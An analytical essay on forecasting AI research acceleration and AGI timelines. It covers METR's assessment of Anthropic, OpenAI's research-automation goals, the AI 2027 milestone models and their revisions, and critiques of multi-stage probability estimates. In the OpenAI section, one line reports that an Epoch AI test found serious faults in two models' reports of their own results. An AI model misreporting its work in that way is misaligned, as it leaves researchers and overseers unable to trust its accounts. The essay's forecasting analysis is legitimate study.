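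Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

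On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Meeting a milestone by forecast

Letting a company count a milestone as met on the basis of a forecast has an advantage, because speed takes a long time to measure. METR had about a year of data on the faster trend and still got an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had to wait until the whole interval was above two, its research might run at double speed for many months before the threshold applied, and officials and companies need warnings early enough to act on them. Anthropic's staff can also see unreleased models that outsiders can't. Mowshowitz reports that adding such models to the public data raised the estimated speed-up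 from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Counting expectations also makes it harder for a company to avoid a threshold on a technicality. A company that measures 1.97 can say it is below two, but if progress is speeding up and it sees no obstacles, it would have more trouble denying that it expects to reach two.

The drawback is that the milestone's date no longer marks when the speed-up happened. An entry for November 10, 2026 records when Anthropic declared an expectation, but its research may have reached double speed earlier or may do so later. If it never does, there is no obvious rule for removing the entry. A reliable record would need two dates, one for the declaration and one for the observed speed-up.

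The declaration is also weaker evidence for other forecasters, because anyone who moves an AGI date earlier in response is partly copying Anthropic's forecast without seeing most of the data behind it. In May 2026, METR concluded that a February report by Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, and that the staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Outside forecasters have been wrong too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI acceleration, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

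Anthropic could keep the early warning and lose less of the evidence by giving its expectation a probability and a deadline. For example, it might forecast an 80% chance that its index will grow at least twice as fast as the old trend between October 2026 and October 2027. After that year, anyone with the scores could grade the forecast.

Other companies define their thresholds differently, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research, and it listed both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance of a reported crossing by late 2027. Given the different definitions, this doesn't show that Google DeepMind is behind Anthropic.

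### What separates an intern from a researcher

OpenAI's next goal is a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend). Kahn describes it as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Neither description specifies what the system must achieve to meet the goal. A system that found one small improvement could arguably count as advancing deep learning, so OpenAI will again have a lot of freedom to decide whether it has succeeded.

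At least four abilities separate the two goals, and the public evidence about them is uneven:

- Working for days without help: OpenAI measures this through its intervention rate, but the published figure covers only tasks of four to eight hours.
- Choosing what to work on: OpenAI reports that planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. That measures volume, and a good decision may take only a sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.
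- Having a useful new idea: Epoch AI tested this directly on one problem, and both models failed.
- Judging and reporting results honestly: the same test found serious faults in both models' reports.

OpenAI therefore has a trend for at most the first ability, and its announcement contains no test of the other three. A task list from Epoch AI could help fill this gap. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI used the phases to sort its agents' output. If it also published success rates for each phase, people could see whether the agents were getting better at planning or merely writing more code.

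The missing abilities matter even if they take up little of a researcher's time. Suppose agents do three-quarters of the work on a project and people do the rest. If the agents become ten times faster than people, the project takes 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 of its original time, so it goes about three times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only four times as fast. OpenAI expects a similar limit, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of its researchers' effort. An AI that could do the remaining quarter would remove this limit, though computing power could still hold research back. This is why the gap between intern and researcher so strongly affects forecasts like *AI 2027*.

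Reaching the first goal on schedule would be some evidence of OpenAI's ability to plan, but only weak evidence that it will meet the second date. Suppose a forecaster gave OpenAI a 90% chance of announcing the intern on time if the researcher was going to arrive by March 2028, and a 75% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the announcement would raise a 50% forecast for the researcher only to about 55%. Agents that needed steadily less help on week-long projects, or a model that matched a training method it had never seen, would be much stronger evidence.

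## AI 2027 and its successors: a forecast built from a chain of milestones

The step from AI research intern to AI researcher is one of a longer series that forecasters have tried to date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined company whose AI takes over its programming, then its research, and soon surpasses people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced the scenario. The group has revised its calculations several times since, and each revision shows which numbers the dates depend on.

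The chain has three main milestones:

- Superhuman coder: AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
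- Superintelligence: AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

*AI 2027* places all three within months of each other in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but it was not their median, because they gave better than even odds to the years after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication and that his co-authors' medians were later still.

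### Extending METR's time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach the length expected of a superhuman coder. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

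Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but an AI's horizon on METR's tasks overstates what it could do inside an AI company. METR's tasks come with clearer goals and feedback than real work, and its human testers were competent newcomers to each task, not the best people for the job.

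| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | Lifland: 10 years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The forecasters gave the accelerating curve in the last row a probability of 40 to 45%. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length might have no limit to its horizon. But METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, so the AI's horizon stays finite if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer.

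It is too early to tell which curve is right. Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model in April 2026, and METR estimated its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is 3.6 doublings in about 13 months, though METR revised its tasks during that time. This much growth would take 16 months on the steady curve and 14 on the accelerating curve, so both were slightly too slow. The curves differ by only two months over this period, but they reach Lifland's threshold three years apart.

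Recent doublings seem faster than earlier ones. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to show whether this will continue. Planned Obsolescence forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure it. Lifland and Jurkovic also point out that METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so it's hard to say what a ten-year horizon would mean in human terms.

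### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human researchers on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates.

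| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland's median in months (80% range) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects, given clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do so in files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Do so from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
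| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown | Whatever else a superhuman coder turns out to need | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

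Each milestone includes the one before it, so the order is certain, but the estimates of the time between them are mostly judgement. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic looked at METR's "messier" tasks, which resemble real work more closely. On tasks longer than an hour, AI reached a given success rate on messy tasks about seven months later than on tidy ones. On shorter tasks the delay was 15 months. He still estimated three months, because he expected AI to close much of this gap while learning to do longer projects. The FutureSearch forecasters estimated 18 months because they thought that work without feedback would require better planning and memory.

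The forecasters added the unknown gap to allow for what they had missed, but they had little basis for its size. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this style of forecasting has a poor record, because people find new gaps once AI has closed the ones they knew about. The reply there is that people could usually tell in advance that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI far from superhuman coding, although they once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess.

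### Why uncertain gaps add up to more than their medians

Adding the medians in the table doesn't give the median of the total. Suppose a chain has three independent gaps, each with a median of one year and an 80% range from three months to four years. If each gap follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the median total is about four years, not three. Lifland and Jurkovic used this distribution for most of their gaps.

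This is because delays can be much larger than time savings. A gap at the fast end of its range takes nine months less than the median, while a gap at the slow end takes three years more. With three gaps, there is a good chance that at least one will be slow.

If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the total would be three times the length of any one of them, with a median of three years and an 80% range of nine months to 12 years. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed an intermediate correlation of 0.7, reasoning that the difficulties of the different abilities are probably related. They had no record of past gaps from which to calculate the figure.

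### How AI research assistance shortens later gaps

The table lists gaps at the 2024 pace of progress, but the forecasters expected the pace to rise as AI took over more of the research. They attributed half of all progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and expected AI to speed up only the algorithms. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40 times.

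In a simplified version of the simulation, the pace after the company has covered a fraction *f* of the total distance is

pace = (1 + 8.5^f) / 2.

The pace is 1 at the start, about 2 halfway and 4.75 at the end. At that pace, Lifland's 42.5 months shrink to about 23 calendar months, 16 for the first half of the distance and seven for the second. Later gaps therefore take less calendar time even if they are no easier.

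The forecasters also assumed in their simulation that growth in computing power would halve from 2029, because investors couldn't keep raising their spending at the same rate. Progress therefore slows in any simulated run that hasn't reached the final milestone by then. This is one reason the forecasts combine an early peak with a long tail of late dates.

Lifland's median for this method was December 2028, with a 10% chance of a date before December 2025 and at least a 10% chance of one after 2050. After allowing for factors outside the simulation, his median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

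### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of these calculations that objected, among other things, to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting length, even if an AI in 2025 could do only a nanosecond of human work.

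Titotal also extended the formulas back in time and found that they fitted the past poorly, both for time horizons and for how much AI had sped up research. The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for the RE-Bench date and did not directly use the curve through the benchmark's scores. Finally, titotal drew several curves that fitted METR's data about equally well, including some that reached superhuman coding within about a year and one that never reached it.

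The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its later reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, attributes the poor fit with the past largely to a bug in the code. Fixing the bug pushed Lifland's median for the time-horizon method back nine months. This fix and other corrections, many of them prompted by a second reviewer, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

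The group defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They also rejected titotal's view that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform legal work, and the group thinks a flawed calculation plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

The reply is a reasonable defence of modelling, but it doesn't make the median reliable. Ordinary corrections moved the median by more than two years, when the predicted event was only about two years away. Other models have the same problem. According to the reply, correcting some key estimates in an earlier model by Tom Davidson moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

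### The revised model and its 2026 updates

In December 2025, the group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model. It also changed the first milestone to a slightly easier one, the "automated coder". This is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
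|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for the start of rapid, AI-driven progress) | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The ranges around these medians have been very wide. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10–90% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

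The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mostly because measurements showed that new models had kept up the faster time-horizon trend. Over ten doublings, that shortens the forecast by 15 months. He also changed his opinion of the horizon that an automated coder needs, lowering it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months.

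By August, the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures: AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months and that an automated coder would bring it to 20. The calculation is

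log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which gives a date around May 2028.

This method has a better-defined endpoint, but its starting point, current uplift, is much less certain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months, ending in 2030. An internal Anthropic survey put uplift at 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

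All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions with no stake in the outcome stress-test such influential models, as they do in climate science and economics.

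### November 2026: a surprising measurement

The largest change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches METR's estimates that the overall pace was 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). A speedup of that size came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

 

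In August, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

To update the model, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the contribution to have been 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than in most of the remaining futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

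The new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that METR presented the 80% share as a guess, and its 95% interval for the overall speed-up started at 1.5. At that lower end, AI's contribution would be 1.4. A forecaster who trusted the August model should have doubted the measurement. Suppose METR was seven times as likely to report such a figure if the acceleration was real as it was if the acceleration wasn't. A 4% prior chance that the acceleration was real would then rise to only 23%. The forecasters had good reason to trust their old model less than this calculation assumes, but a model that has just failed badly is an unreliable basis for the next forecast. They looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

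Earlier evidence had put the same quantity behind schedule. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's contribution to research was at only 17% of the predicted level. Within nine months, the estimate of that contribution, which drives the whole chain, went from far behind schedule to ahead of it. The change probably reflects both real progress and the difficulty of measuring the quantity.

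### What a short first gap implies about the next

Discarding the simulated futures that don't match events is useful only if the early part of a future is related to the later part. Two gaps show how much this matters. As before, each has a median of one year and an 80% range from three months to four years, and the logarithms of their lengths have a correlation of *r*. If the first gap took *x* years, the median for the second is

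x^r years.

Suppose the first gap took only three months, so *x* is 0.25:

| Correlation *r* | Median for the second gap | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 0.25–4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 0.15–1.7 years |
| 0.7 | 0.38 years | 0.14–1.0 years |
| 1 | 0.25 years | Exactly 0.25 years |

An early success changes the forecast for later steps only to the extent that the gaps between milestones are correlated. The forecast for the second gap would stay the same if there were no correlation, and with perfect correlation the first gap would determine the second. With the correlation of 0.7 that Lifland and Jurkovic chose, the early success cuts the median for the second gap from a year to four and a half months.

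The correlation between milestones probably varies along the chain. Successive doublings of the time horizon have taken similar amounts of time, so the time one takes is a good guide to the time the next will take. We have less reason to think that fast progress on tidy programming tasks predicts fast progress on vague ones, and nobody can estimate a correlation with the unknown gap.

Forecasters also learn little from reaching a milestone they already expected. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then gave the chance again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose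 only to 20.5%. Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, because many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027.

When everyone expects a milestone to be reached, a delay is more informative than success. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 90% chance and a later event a 20% chance, reaching the milestone can raise the chance of the later event to 22% at most (0.20 ÷ 0.90), while missing it could lower that chance to zero.

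A member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should reduce the forecast's uncertainty on average, but that slow progress could increase it by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

### Multiplying probabilities: Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Forecasters can also estimate the probability that each step will happen by a deadline, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less.

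| Step by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
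| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Critics think such calculations are examples of what Yudkowsky called the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend not to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. He thinks they also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100% and overlook other routes to the same result.

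The first error can be very large. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of success when considered alone. If the steps are independent, the project has a 0.6% chance of success. But suppose there are two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each step has a 95% chance and a hard one where each has a 25% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on average, but the project has about a 30% chance, nearly all of it from the easy world. After one success, the chance of the next rises to 80%, because the success makes the easy world more likely. This is another form of the correlation between gaps discussed earlier.

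Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can answer that multiplying is correct if the probabilities are properly conditional, as theirs were meant to be, and that their definition makes every step necessary. They also argued that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high numbers; the ten probabilities would have to average about 79% (as a geometric mean). The dispute is then whether they raised the later figures enough. Each step has a single probability, which has to cover both early and late arrivals of cheap AGI. The 60% and 46% for robots and chip factories would look low if cheap AGI arrived in 2030, with 13 years to help design them, and high if it arrived in 2042.

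None of the ten steps is settled, since the deadline is 2043, but events have tested some of them:

- Learning: GPT-6 Astra learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than the median human tester. Learning a job over months remains a weakness.
- Cost: Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that AI was already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median METR task. This covers only tasks that AI can do, so it doesn't establish the cost of replacing a whole worker.
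- Robots: Figure's robots succeeded in 56% of their attempts at three household chores, which is far from cheap, good robots at scale.
- Derailments: no war, pandemic, depression or regulation had stopped AI progress by December 2026. If the five risks are spread evenly over 20 years, surviving the first three and a half raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.47%.

The cost step matters most because it had the lowest probability. In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Kokotajlo criticises a forecast by Sanders, apparently this one, for assuming that transformative AI would need 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power to run as GPT-4. Treating the learning and cost steps as certain would raise the product to 6.2%, and treating the algorithms step as certain too would raise it to 10.4%, leaving doubt only about robots, factories and politics.
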